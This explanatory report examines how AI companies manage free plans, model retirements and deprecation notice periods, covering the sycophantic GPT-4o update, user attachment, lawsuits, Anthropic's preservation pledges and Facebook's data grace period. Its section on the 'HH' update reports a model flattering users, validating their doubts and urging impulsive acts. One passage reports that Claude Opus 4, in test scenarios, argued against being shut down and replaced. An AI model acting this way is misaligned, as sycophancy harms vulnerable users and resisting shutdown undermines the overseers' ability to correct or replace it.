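From 17 May 2021, GitLab (2021) required new free users to verify a credit or debit card before they could use the free minutes. It called the measure imperfect but argued that each extra barrier makes abuse "more difficult and expensive". Users without a card could still run tests on their own machines. In the company's forum thread *Preventing Crypto Mining abuse on SaaS*, one user suggested giving unverified accounts 60 minutes a month and verified accounts 400, so that newcomers could at least try the product.

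GitLab exempted everyone who had joined before that date, but said it would extend the check if abuse from existing accounts continued. The exemption fits the fairness research well, since new users, like new employees, have no earlier terms to lose. In another of Kahneman and colleagues' questions, 83 percent of respondents thought it unfair to cut an employee's wage from $9 to $7 because other workers had become cheaper, but only 27 percent thought it unfair to pay a replacement $7 after the employee left.

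Exempting existing users works if most of the abuse comes from new accounts, as may have been true of miners who kept signing up for more free minutes. It would be far less useful to an AI company that discovers a danger after it has 800 million users. In November 2021, GitLab went further and announced that it would extend its usage quotas to public projects outside its open source programme, because their very generous allowances had attracted miners. It said these users accounted for 5 percent of its usage.

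In August 2022 Heroku, a Salesforce service that runs other people's web applications, announced that it would close all its free plans from 28 November. It wrote that its teams were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse of those plans. Another reason was that it wanted to concentrate on business customers. An application and a database, both previously free, would then cost at least $16 a month together.

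Heroku gave users about three months to prepare for the end of its free plan. After the deadline, it switched off free applications until their owners paid and began queuing free databases for deletion (Heroku, 2022). Students, teachers and hobbyists had relied on the plan for years, according to RedMonk's *The End of Heroku's Free Tier* (2022). Heroku promised a programme for students and nonprofits, but its main remedy for abuse by some free users was to remove the plan for all of them, including many who had done nothing wrong.

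GitLab preserved much more of what honest users valued than Heroku did, but this took a series of adjustments over several months. Both companies could act gradually because the abuse mostly wasted their money and computing time. An AI company may have to act within hours if its free users are harming other people.

### ChatGPT's free plan and its advertisers

OpenAI has kept ChatGPT free and turned to advertising to pay for it. Altman had once described advertising as a "last resort" (Storyboard18, 2026), but in January 2026 he confirmed that ads were coming and cited the cost of infrastructure. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a trial from 9 February for adults in the United States on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. Free users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

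OpenAI's ad business grew quickly, reaching $1 billion in annualized revenue by 31 August, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI said the ads helped keep ChatGPT available to more than 1 billion weekly users. In October it planned to test picture ads beside the images people generate, except on the Plus and Pro plans, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

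A billion dollars a year spread over a billion users is about $1 each, or eight cents a month. In the hypothetical example, that wouldn't quite pay for a screening step that adds 20 percent, but it would pay many times over for one that adds 1 percent. The average includes subscribers who don't see ads and people in countries where ads had barely begun, so users who do see ads must bring in more.

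Advertising can also make a free plan harder to restrict. A free user who leaves saves the company money, at least in the short run, but once the plan carries ads, the company loses some revenue with each lost user or message, and advertisers have paid to reach a large audience. In a statement quoted by CMOtech, OpenAI presented its ads as a way to give people "fewer usage limits". If users come to expect looser limits, tightening them later will be more awkward.

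But ads also give a company a commercial reason to build some of the tools that safety requires. OpenAI says it won't show ads near sensitive subjects such as mental health, or to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. To do this, it has to estimate ages and recognise topics on the free plan. A company could use similar systems to decide who gets access to a risky feature.

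The promises OpenAI made when it introduced ads are mostly about the ads themselves. It says it "will always remain true" that answers are independent, conversations are private and people control their experience. It has also promised always to offer a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan. These commitments are permanent, even though the product is less than a year old. But they don't fix how many free messages people get, which model answers them or whether people can make images, so on paper OpenAI can still restrict the parts of the free plan that are most likely to become dangerous.

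### What free access is good for

Charging everyone would remove some of these difficulties, but it would exclude many people who benefit from AI. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that relative growth since July 2023 was fastest in less developed countries, and that over half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, and fast growth is easier from a low starting point. Still, $20 a month is a lot in many of those countries.

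A large free plan can also reveal faults sooner. Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation in 10 million. Testers who hold 100,000 conversations before release have about a 1 percent chance of seeing the failure. If 800 million people each have one conversation a day, it happens about 80 times a day. The company will learn from these failures only if it monitors conversations or makes it easy to complain, and users keep encountering them in the meantime. Finding a fault this way may be acceptable if it produces a silly answer, but not if it helps somebody build a weapon.

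Outsiders could measure the abuse on Grok because the images were public, but nobody outside xAI could have done the same for the standalone app. The images being public therefore helped people discover the abuse more than free access did. A company could give researchers data on misuse without giving everyone every feature.

Supporters of free access can also argue that people shut out of a well-guarded model will turn to one with no safeguards, and some certainly would. But Oh's figures suggest that much of the demand on Grok came from convenience. Five specialised sites averaged 79 images an hour each, or about 395 together, and Grok was producing 17 times that total. Most of the people using Grok for these images had probably not used such sites before, and many would not have looked for one if X had removed the feature. The argument better supports a free service with working safeguards,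 which gives people less reason to look elsewhere, than a free feature that already does what the unguarded sites do.

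## Users' attachment to a particular model

Someone who loses a free allowance can pay for more or try a rival's service, but many of the people who lost GPT-4o in August 2025 wanted only that model, and some called it a friend. OpenAI had never promised to keep it. But according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, long enough for people to form habits around it and grow attached to it.

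### The HH update

OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o after its launch in May 2024. For each update, the company trained the model further by scoring its answers and making the high-scoring kinds more likely. In April 2025 it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often approve of answers that agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes probably weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right.

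OpenAI engineers made many versions of a ChatGPT update, chose a handful that did well on tests of intelligence and safety, and tested those on small groups of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on 25 April 2025.

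Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI found that the model was flattering users and, worse, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

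According to OpenAI's account of what went wrong, its automated tests of behaviour had produced good results, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and nobody had told the expert testers to look for it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some testers said the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the user trials were positive. It later described this as "the wrong call" and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when users like the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

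HH was easy to withdraw because it was three days old, its most vocal users hated it, and OpenAI had a replacement ready. But the replacement, a March version called GG, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Users' attachment had little to do with that decision.

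### Removal and restoration

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o and seven other older models from ChatGPT. During the launch demonstration for GPT-5, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. One goal of the removal, as Willison noted, was to get rid of the confusing menu for choosing a model. GPT-5 was also less likely to validate whatever users said, but OpenAI didn't present the removal as a safety measure.

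*OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that some subscribers cancelled. Altman relented the next day. By 12 August, GPT-4o was back in the menu for every paying user, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He called the sudden removal a mistake because people had depended on the old models in their work. According to Platformer, he also wrote that attachment to AI models "feels different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology.

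OpenAI had seen that kind of attachment before. In 2020 its technology powered Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and many users fell in love with the friends they created. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

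OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, but it gave OpenAI a reason to be careful with a version that brought people back every day.

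### Why people protested

The protesters posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 percent expressed emotional attachment, 13 percent described depending on the model for work, and some did both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A person who thinks this way can't move the relationship to another company's model, so the only remedy is to make OpenAI bring GPT-4o back.

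The way OpenAI removed the model may have made users' reactions worse. Lai searched the posts for language about losing a choice and for claims about users' rights. Of the 31 posts that used strong words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52 percent) also made claims about rights, compared with about 15 percent of posts with milder language or none. Expressions of grief showed no such pattern. However, 31 posts is a small sample, and an angry person may be more likely to use both kinds of language whatever the cause. All the posts came from 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how many ChatGPT users felt the same way.

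Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. About 23,000 of them gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could be counted under two headings.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
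| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and shared working history | 11% |

An AI model sorted the posts, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag are not typical users. Still, both studies suggest that emotional attachment was the most common motive and that many protesters had other motives. A company could address some of those with a better replacement or more notice, but a better replacement doesn't help someone who believes a friend has died.

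Emotional attachment is an unusual constraint because the behaviour that makes a model dangerous can also make people defend it. A model that validates everything its users say will win the loyalty of some of the people it is harming. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, and that this attachment is itself a safety concern. But users turned against HH, the most sycophantic version, within a weekend, so flattery has to be subtle enough, or last long enough, to win people over.

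### From restoration to retirement

OpenAI found a way to make GPT-4o safer without taking it away. By late September 2025, ChatGPT could pass a conversation on a sensitive or emotional subject to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Of the five safety actions, this was a restriction rather than a withdrawal, and it was less visible. Wu found that posting increased again when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the change. About 8 percent of the posts that Wu could interpret were about interventions of this kind. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o, but the change then took away the emotional conversations that some users mainly valued it for.

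OpenAI also faced commercial pressure in the opposite direction. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and customers could soon choose a friendlier personality for the newer models.

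On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said its newer models offered the warmth and creative help users had asked for, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. With several hundred million users a day, that would still be several hundred thousand people. The figure understates the model's popularity among users who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers and everyone had a different model by default.

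OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice. Altman had promised "plenty" of notice, and Platformer had argued for at least several months. Altman's vague wording gave OpenAI flexibility, but it also let users expect much more. The retirement did not affect the API at that point.

This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, even though Wu recorded more posts around it in February than during the August protest. The volume of complaints was therefore a poor guide to how constrained the company was. In August OpenAI had removed a model that most people were using, without warning, and many found its successor cold. By February most users had switched to newer models, and the company had built some of what they missed into those models. It had also had six months to prepare. Any of these differences could explain why the outcome changed, and we can't tell from a single case which ones mattered.

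OpenAI did not give safety as its main reason for either removal, so we can't tell from the August protest how users would have reacted if OpenAI had said plainly that GPT-4o was harming people.

### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI that August. According to their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that these suits allege OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

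In February 2026 a California court brought together twelve cases in San Francisco as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The number had risen to 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Not all of the cases concern GPT-4o, and one is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT.

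Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the October complaints mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent.

Much is already established without the courts. OpenAI admits that HH was sycophantic, that it overruled testers who had doubts about it, and that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These facts don't prove that the chatbot caused any particular death. They also don't prove that OpenAI ignored warnings when it first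 released GPT-4o in 2024, because the documented doubts about HH came almost a year later.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families suing it over deaths call it a product with a defective design. A maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. If the families win that argument, OpenAI will bear more of the cost of leaving a harmful model in place, and protests by attached users will count for less when it decides whether to withdraw the model. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes relatives who are still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

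### Whether restoration prolonged a danger

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for about six months after OpenAI brought it back. Reasonable evidence suggests that its replacement, GPT-5, was safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media compared the two models in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The MIT researchers also found a significant improvement in simulated crises. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

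The people who went back to GPT-4o were also probably more vulnerable than average, since attachment was one of the main reasons to choose it. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. Another 0.07 percent, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The sample covered all of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how many of these people were using GPT-4o.

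A sudden removal can also hurt people. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, accepted that ChatGPT should be more careful with life advice, but pointed out that losing that advice without warning could be painful for someone who already relies on it. Research on companion apps provides some evidence for this. Lai describes earlier studies of Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in 2023, which users experienced as the death of their companion, and of the closure of another app, Soulmate, after which some people tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. These studies record grief but don't measure whether it led to lasting illness.

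OpenAI didn't rely on this argument when it explained the restoration. It said that some subscribers needed more time to move their work, especially creative work, and liked GPT-4o's style and warmth. Needing more time justifies a notice period, but Altman brought the model back with no end date. A company worried about dependent users would have had reason to set an end date, steer emotional conversations to a safer model from the first day, and help users with the change. OpenAI did start steering such conversations to a safer model, but several weeks later.

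OpenAI's choice of who got the model back is also hard to justify as care for users. Free users lost GPT-4o in August and never got it back in ChatGPT, though some of them must have been just as attached to it as subscribers were. This difference may provide useful evidence, because OpenAI could compare heavy GPT-4o users on the free plan with similar subscribers and look for signs of distress in both groups over the following months. The groups would differ in income and other ways, but the comparison would still reveal more about the effects of the restoration than the lawsuits can, since Raine died before the restoration and Habib died after the model was retired.

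Restoring GPT-4o probably extended some people's exposure to a less safe model, though nobody has shown how much harm followed. The stronger criticism is that by removing the model overnight, OpenAI left itself a choice between prolonging that exposure and abruptly cutting off users who depended on the model. If it had given several months' notice in May 2025 and rerouted emotional conversations away from GPT-4o in the meantime, it would have protected dependent users from both harms.

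### Anthropic's promises about retired models

Anthropic has faced a milder form of the same attachment. On 2 August 2025, around 200 people held a funeral in a San Francisco warehouse for Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic had begun shutting off after two months' notice. In November, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences, but it did not promise to act on them.

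Anthropic gave several reasons for retiring models more gently, including the interests of users attached to them, research on old models and the possibility that models have experiences that matter morally. Another reason was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and misbehaved when it had no acceptable way to object. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement will make such behaviour less likely. This is plausible but unproven, and the company says it also needs to train models to react better.

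Storing a model's weights costs much less than running the model. If the weights take up two terabytes and secure storage costs $25 per terabyte each month, storage costs $600 a year. A server with eight chips at $2 an hour each costs about $140,000 a year if it runs constantly, and a popular model needs many servers. Commenters on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, discussed a compromise in which Anthropic would restart old models from time to time. One objected that this would cost nearly as much as running them full-time and bring few of the other benefits. Someone replied that a monthly run needs very little computing, although it would cost more if the old software was hard to reinstall.

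The pledge hardly limits what Anthropic can do for safety. The company can still withdraw a model from every user within minutes, and restrict, monitor or change the models it continues to serve. Because it keeps the weights, it can even hold the interview after an emergency withdrawal. The pledge rules out only deletion, the one irreversible step, so it keeps Anthropic's options open. It could cause trouble if a regulator ordered Anthropic to destroy a model, or if the company decided that an old model was too dangerous to keep because it might be stolen. Anthropic's announcement contains no exception for either case.

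Continued access is a bigger commitment. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of its app and to developers who ask for it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the model was especially popular with users and researchers. Opus 3 had asked for somewhere to publish its reflections, so Anthropic also gave it a newsletter for at least three months, and staff review each essay before posting it. Anthropic can easily stop the newsletter, but it may find the model harder to remove, because people who saw it stay available after one retirement will have some reason to expect that to continue.

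Anthropic wrote that it was "not committing to similar actions for every model", and that the cost grows roughly in line with the number of models it serves. That statement protects it from having to keep every model available. But users of the next popular model will know that Opus 3 was kept available, and they may ask for the same treatment. If Anthropic wants to be able to refuse, or to remove Opus 3 itself after finding a danger, it would help to publish the conditions for continued access before users start relying on that access.

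## Promises of a stable programming interface

Like GPT-4o's admirers, developers want AI companies to leave models unchanged, but their reasons are more practical. A change to a model can break software they have spent weeks fitting to it.

### Why developers want a snapshot

Suppose a hotel chain uses a model to sort guests' emails into bookings, complaints and cancellations. Its developers write a prompt (the instructions that accompany each email), try it on 500 old emails and find that the model mistakes polite complaints for bookings. They add a sentence to the prompt and test again. After twenty rounds the prompt works, although perhaps nobody can explain why one of its sentences helps. The chain's other software expects a one-word answer, so a newer model could sort emails better and still break the system by replying in a full sentence.

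In April 2025, Ted Sanders of OpenAI explained why the company wasn't yet retiring a model called o3-mini. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2025), he wrote that a new model will always do worse on some prompts, especially those "tuned to the quirks of the older model". He believed the successor was much better but wanted to hear from developers first.

With a snapshot, the hotel keeps the same weights until the AI company retires that version. The alternative is an alias, a name that stands for whichever version is current. Google automatically moves some of its aliases to the newest stable model, so developers who use them get both improvements and unexpected changes without doing anything.

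In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, a post on Google's forum, a developer reported that the model had become less consistent at classifying batches of 33 short audio clips, although the settings hadn't changed since April. The developer asked whether Google had swapped the model under the same name, and whether any name was guaranteed to always refer to the same model. Something else could have caused the change, but other causes are hard to investigate when a developer can't rule out a swap.

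A snapshot also preserves a model's faults, which is a problem for safety. Suppose a snapshot handles 20 million requests a day and gives a dangerous answer to one in a million. It would give 20 dangerous answers a day, or about 3,600 over a six-month notice period. Even if the company fixes the fault in its next model within a week, customers who stay on the old one will still have it.

Keeping old snapshots available also adds to the work of preventing misuse. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 18 models that the company had not yet retired. If somebody discovers a new jailbreak, Anthropic has to find out which of the 18 it works on. An attacker needs only the least protected of them, as long as it is capable enough to be useful.

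### Hyrum's law

Software is hard to change once many people use it. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, the promises in its documentation stop mattering, because "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". The 2020 book *Software Engineering at Google* gives the example of a hash table, a common way of storing data. Programmers know that the order in which a hash table lists its contents can change, but some still write programs that fail when it does.

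The documentation for ordinary software at least covers most of what users need. A payment service, for example, can specify what happens when a card expires. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a language model, so nearly everything that developers rely on is undocumented, including how long its answers are, how it handles spelling mistakes, and how often it refuses. The hotel's developers found the one-word answer, which is one of these undocumented behaviors, by experiment.

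People can also depend on a model's dangerous behaviour. A security firm may use a model to write attack code for testing its clients' defences, and a hospital may use the same model to check lethal doses of a drug. If the AI company retrains the model to refuse these requests because criminals and suicidal people also make them, it breaks two legitimate products that it may not know exist.

Hyrum's law depends on the number of users, which is why growth matters. A company with thirty customers can call each of them before it changes something. With a million developers, it has to assume that any fix will hurt someone, and it will usually hear from those people before anyone the fix protected. But Hyrum's law predicts only that somebody will depend on a behaviour. It doesn't follow that the company owes them that behaviour, and written terms can make this clear before they start building.

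### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Some safeguards, such as refusing certain requests, are trained into the model's weights, so improving them means changing the weights. A company that has promised to keep a snapshot fixed can release the improved model as a new snapshot, but it can't update the old one without breaking that promise.

Other safeguards, such as Anthropic's classifiers, run outside the model. A company can also limit suspicious accounts or send risky conversations to another model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o users in ChatGPT. A company can update a classifier in an afternoon and apply it to every snapshot at once, so it can promise developers fixed weights and still respond to a new jailbreak, as long as it hasn't also promised to keep the classifiers the same.

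Developers will still notice a new filter, even if the model snapshot officially hasn't changed. If the filter added as many refusals as Anthropic's first classifiers did, a hotel that processes 10,000 emails a day would get no usable answer for 38 more of them. By Hyrum's law, some developers will come to depend on any observable behavior of the service, including what its filters let through.

The cheapest filters are also model-specific. A probe like Anthropic's reads numbers that mean different things in a model with different weights, so the company would probably have to train and test a probe for each snapshot it wanted to protect this way. A separate classifier that only reads text can protect many models, but it costs far more to run. Long support periods therefore make it harder to use the technique that made screening affordable.

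Filters work well against requests for a nerve agent, which a classifier can recognise in one exchange. They work much less well against sycophancy, where each answer may look kind and the damage builds up over weeks, or against occasional insecure code. For faults like these, the company may have to move people to another model.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI promises six months' notice only for generally available models, meaning those released for normal use. Image models and specialised variants, such as models adapted for coding, get three months. OpenAI may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. The exception for safety or compliance concerns applies to all these periods.

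OpenAI's promise of minimum notice is recent. In March 2023 it announced the end of its Codex programming models three days before the shutdown date, and a copy of the page from late 2025 lists shutdown dates but no minimum notice. By August 2026 OpenAI had adopted the minimums and said that after a safety problem it would give "as much notice as reasonably possible". By November it had removed that sentence and added image models to the three-month group, and on 10 November it gave three months' notice for one of them.

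Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models and many others through its cloud service, schedules a model's retirement for 18 months after launch. It closes the model to new customers after 12 months and sends existing ones a reminder at least 60 days before retirement. It doesn't grant extensions. If it finds "compliance or security issues", it can order an emergency retirement with shorter notice.

Microsoft also tells customers that a generally available model has fixed weights, and that security patches to the software running it "don't affect outputs". Microsoft therefore can't treat a safety repair as one of those patches if it changes what the model writes. It would have to make the repair some other way or use the emergency clause.

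Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. It also publishes the earliest date it expects to retire each model, about a year after release. It lists no safety exception alongside these terms, though its customer contracts may contain one. It retires models to free capacity for new ones.

In late 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised more than it does now, with six months' notice for newer models and guaranteed access to each model until a set date. In 2025, when Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of those newer models, it gave developers 76 days' notice, from 13 August to 28 October. Anthropic kept its guarantee of access until June 2025, but it shortened the notice period for a model that people had adopted under the longer one.

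Google makes the weakest commitment. Its cloud service announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, but doesn't state a minimum notice period. On its separate Gemini API, Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026 and retired it 56 days later, on 8 October, with no earlier warning in its change log. It then redirected requests for the model to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

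| Company | Minimum notice, generally available model | Earliest normal retirement | Safety exception in the published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | None stated | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60 days | 18 months after launch for most models | Yes |
| Anthropic | 60 days | About a year after release | None listed |
| Google | None stated | Given for some models | None listed |

Google has rerouted requests in other cases too. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, the company gave 29 days' notice before it redirected Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two weeks for Gemini 4 Argon, which had been generally available for two months. Rerouting lets a company withdraw a dangerous model quickly while most customers' software keeps running. But customers can no longer learn much from their own earlier safety tests, such as a clinic's test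 of how its chatbot responds to suicidal patients, because they ran those tests on the old model.

Withdrawing a model can also depend on other companies. Anthropic's retirement dates don't apply to the versions of its models that Amazon and Google operate on their cloud platforms, because those partners set their own schedules. This is a minor inconvenience in an ordinary retirement, but in an emergency Anthropic would need the partners to act as fast as it did, and its published terms don't explain how that would work.

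### Three months instead of six

OpenAI's promise was soon tested when, on 14 October 2026, it told developers that it would shut down five snapshots on 14 January 2027: two of GPT-4o and one each of GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. It had removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept them available in the API. Under the six-month minimum, the earliest shutdown date would have been 14 April 2027.

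*The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI gave no reason in its entry for the shutdown. OpenAI had explained earlier retirements. In an email to developers about a batch of models it was closing in 2026, which a forum user reposted in *Deprecation notice*, it cited reliability and a simpler choice of models. It also did not always limit notice to three months, and on 1 October it had announced the end of GPT-5.1 exactly six months ahead.

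The safety exception could explain the difference, but OpenAI didn't invoke it. Eight states sued the company on the day of the notice, partly over sycophantic models, but only the timing suggests a connection. If the models were dangerous enough to justify halving the notice period, it would also be odd to keep them running for another three months. And in May, Microsoft was planning to let its customers run their own fine-tuned versions of the same snapshots until October 2027, although it may have changed its plans since.

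Cost is another possibility, since old models occupy servers that newer ones could use. OpenAI may also have made a mistake, or decided for an unpublished reason that the promise didn't cover these snapshots. Its announcements are consistent with any of these explanations.

The shorter period hurts some customers. Digital Matters warned that the last weeks fall over Christmas and that many small websites have a GPT-4o mini plugin that nobody has touched since 2024. The recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per token but reasons before it answers, which can slow a site down or break older plugin code. Businesses that fine-tuned one of the models, by training it further on their own examples, lose that version on the same day. They will also have less time to prepare another, because OpenAI moved its deadline for new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January to 15 December (Digital Matters,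 *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22*, 2026).

Developers hardly protested in public. On the OpenAI Developer Community forum, a thread about the shutdown "without required notice" had about 200 views and no replies by mid-November. Another thread, a request that OpenAI keep GPT-4.1 until it had "a genuine behavioral replacement", had eight replies. Large customers probably complain to their account managers instead, so a quiet forum is weak evidence that they were content. Still, OpenAI had not changed the January date by late November, even though these developers, unlike GPT-4o's users in ChatGPT, could cite a written minimum notice period.

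OpenAI tells developers that "in some cases" they can keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity, meaning servers reserved for them. This is sensible for an ordinary retirement, since the customers who need more time pay for it, but it would defeat the purpose of retiring a model for safety. A company that sells dedicated capacity needs to keep the right to end it, and must continue screening a model that almost everyone else has stopped using.

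OpenAI has also let shutdown dates slip. In late 2025 it planned to end the test version of its Realtime API, which handles live speech, on 27 February 2026, but did so on 12 May. It didn't explain that change either. A few extra weeks do little harm when a model is merely old, but developers learn that a date may move, and some will put off their preparations.

### Facebook's year of grace

The most damaging example of a grace period comes from Facebook. In its early years as a platform, Facebook let outside apps collect information about the people who installed them and about those people's friends, even if the friends had not installed the app. Developers built dating services, games and marketing tools on this access.

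On 30 April 2014, Facebook announced a new version of its interface that ended most access to friends' data. New apps had to follow the new rules at once, but existing apps could stay on the old version until 30 April 2015 to give their developers time to adapt.

One existing app was a personality quiz by Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge. Facebook later told legislators that it had rejected Kogan's May 2014 application for extra permissions under the new rules. But his app kept its old permissions under the grace period, and from that summer he used it to gather data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. About 300,000 people installed it, and Facebook eventually estimated that the app had exposed the data of up to 87 million people.

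Facebook had already identified the danger, written the right rule and applied it correctly to this app, but the data still got out because the rule did not yet cover existing apps. A shorter grace period might not have kept all the data from getting out, since Kogan could have worked faster, but it would have left him much less time, and he could not have started again with a new app.

Some companies got more than the year. In written answers to a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2018, Facebook listed 61 companies to which it had given extensions, mostly of up to six months. The companies included the delivery firm UPS and the dating app Hinge. In December 2018, a committee of the British parliament published internal Facebook documents obtained from a lawsuit. Its chairman, Damian Collins, concluded that Airbnb, Netflix and others had kept full access to friends' data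 after the change. Facebook replied that the documents gave a one-sided picture, and that the exceptions had let some apps see a list of a user's friends, not the friends' private information.

In 2019, the FTC alleged that Facebook had told the public in April 2014 that apps would no longer collect friends' data, while telling developers that existing apps had another year. It also alleged that some favoured developers still had access to that data in June 2018. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty to settle these and other charges, without admitting them.

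Facebook had a fair argument for giving developers time, since some apps would otherwise have stopped working for users who had done nothing wrong. But it set the same deadline for the whole interface. It could have cut off friends' data within weeks and given developers a year to rewrite everything else, such as sign-in code. An AI company can similarly restrict some uses of a model snapshot and leave the others alone. If a model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, a filter can block biology requests immediately while hotels keep using the model to sort their email until its retirement date.

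### Microsoft's undertaking and the CrowdStrike failure

A promise about an interface can also last so long that people forget what it requires. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on computers. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could not restart until someone repaired them by hand.

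The crash was so severe because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Windows closes an ordinary program that fails and keeps running, but a failure in the kernel stops the whole machine. Security companies want their software in the kernel because it can monitor more activity there, start earlier and resist attackers' attempts to switch it off. Apple had already moved most outside software out of the Mac kernel.

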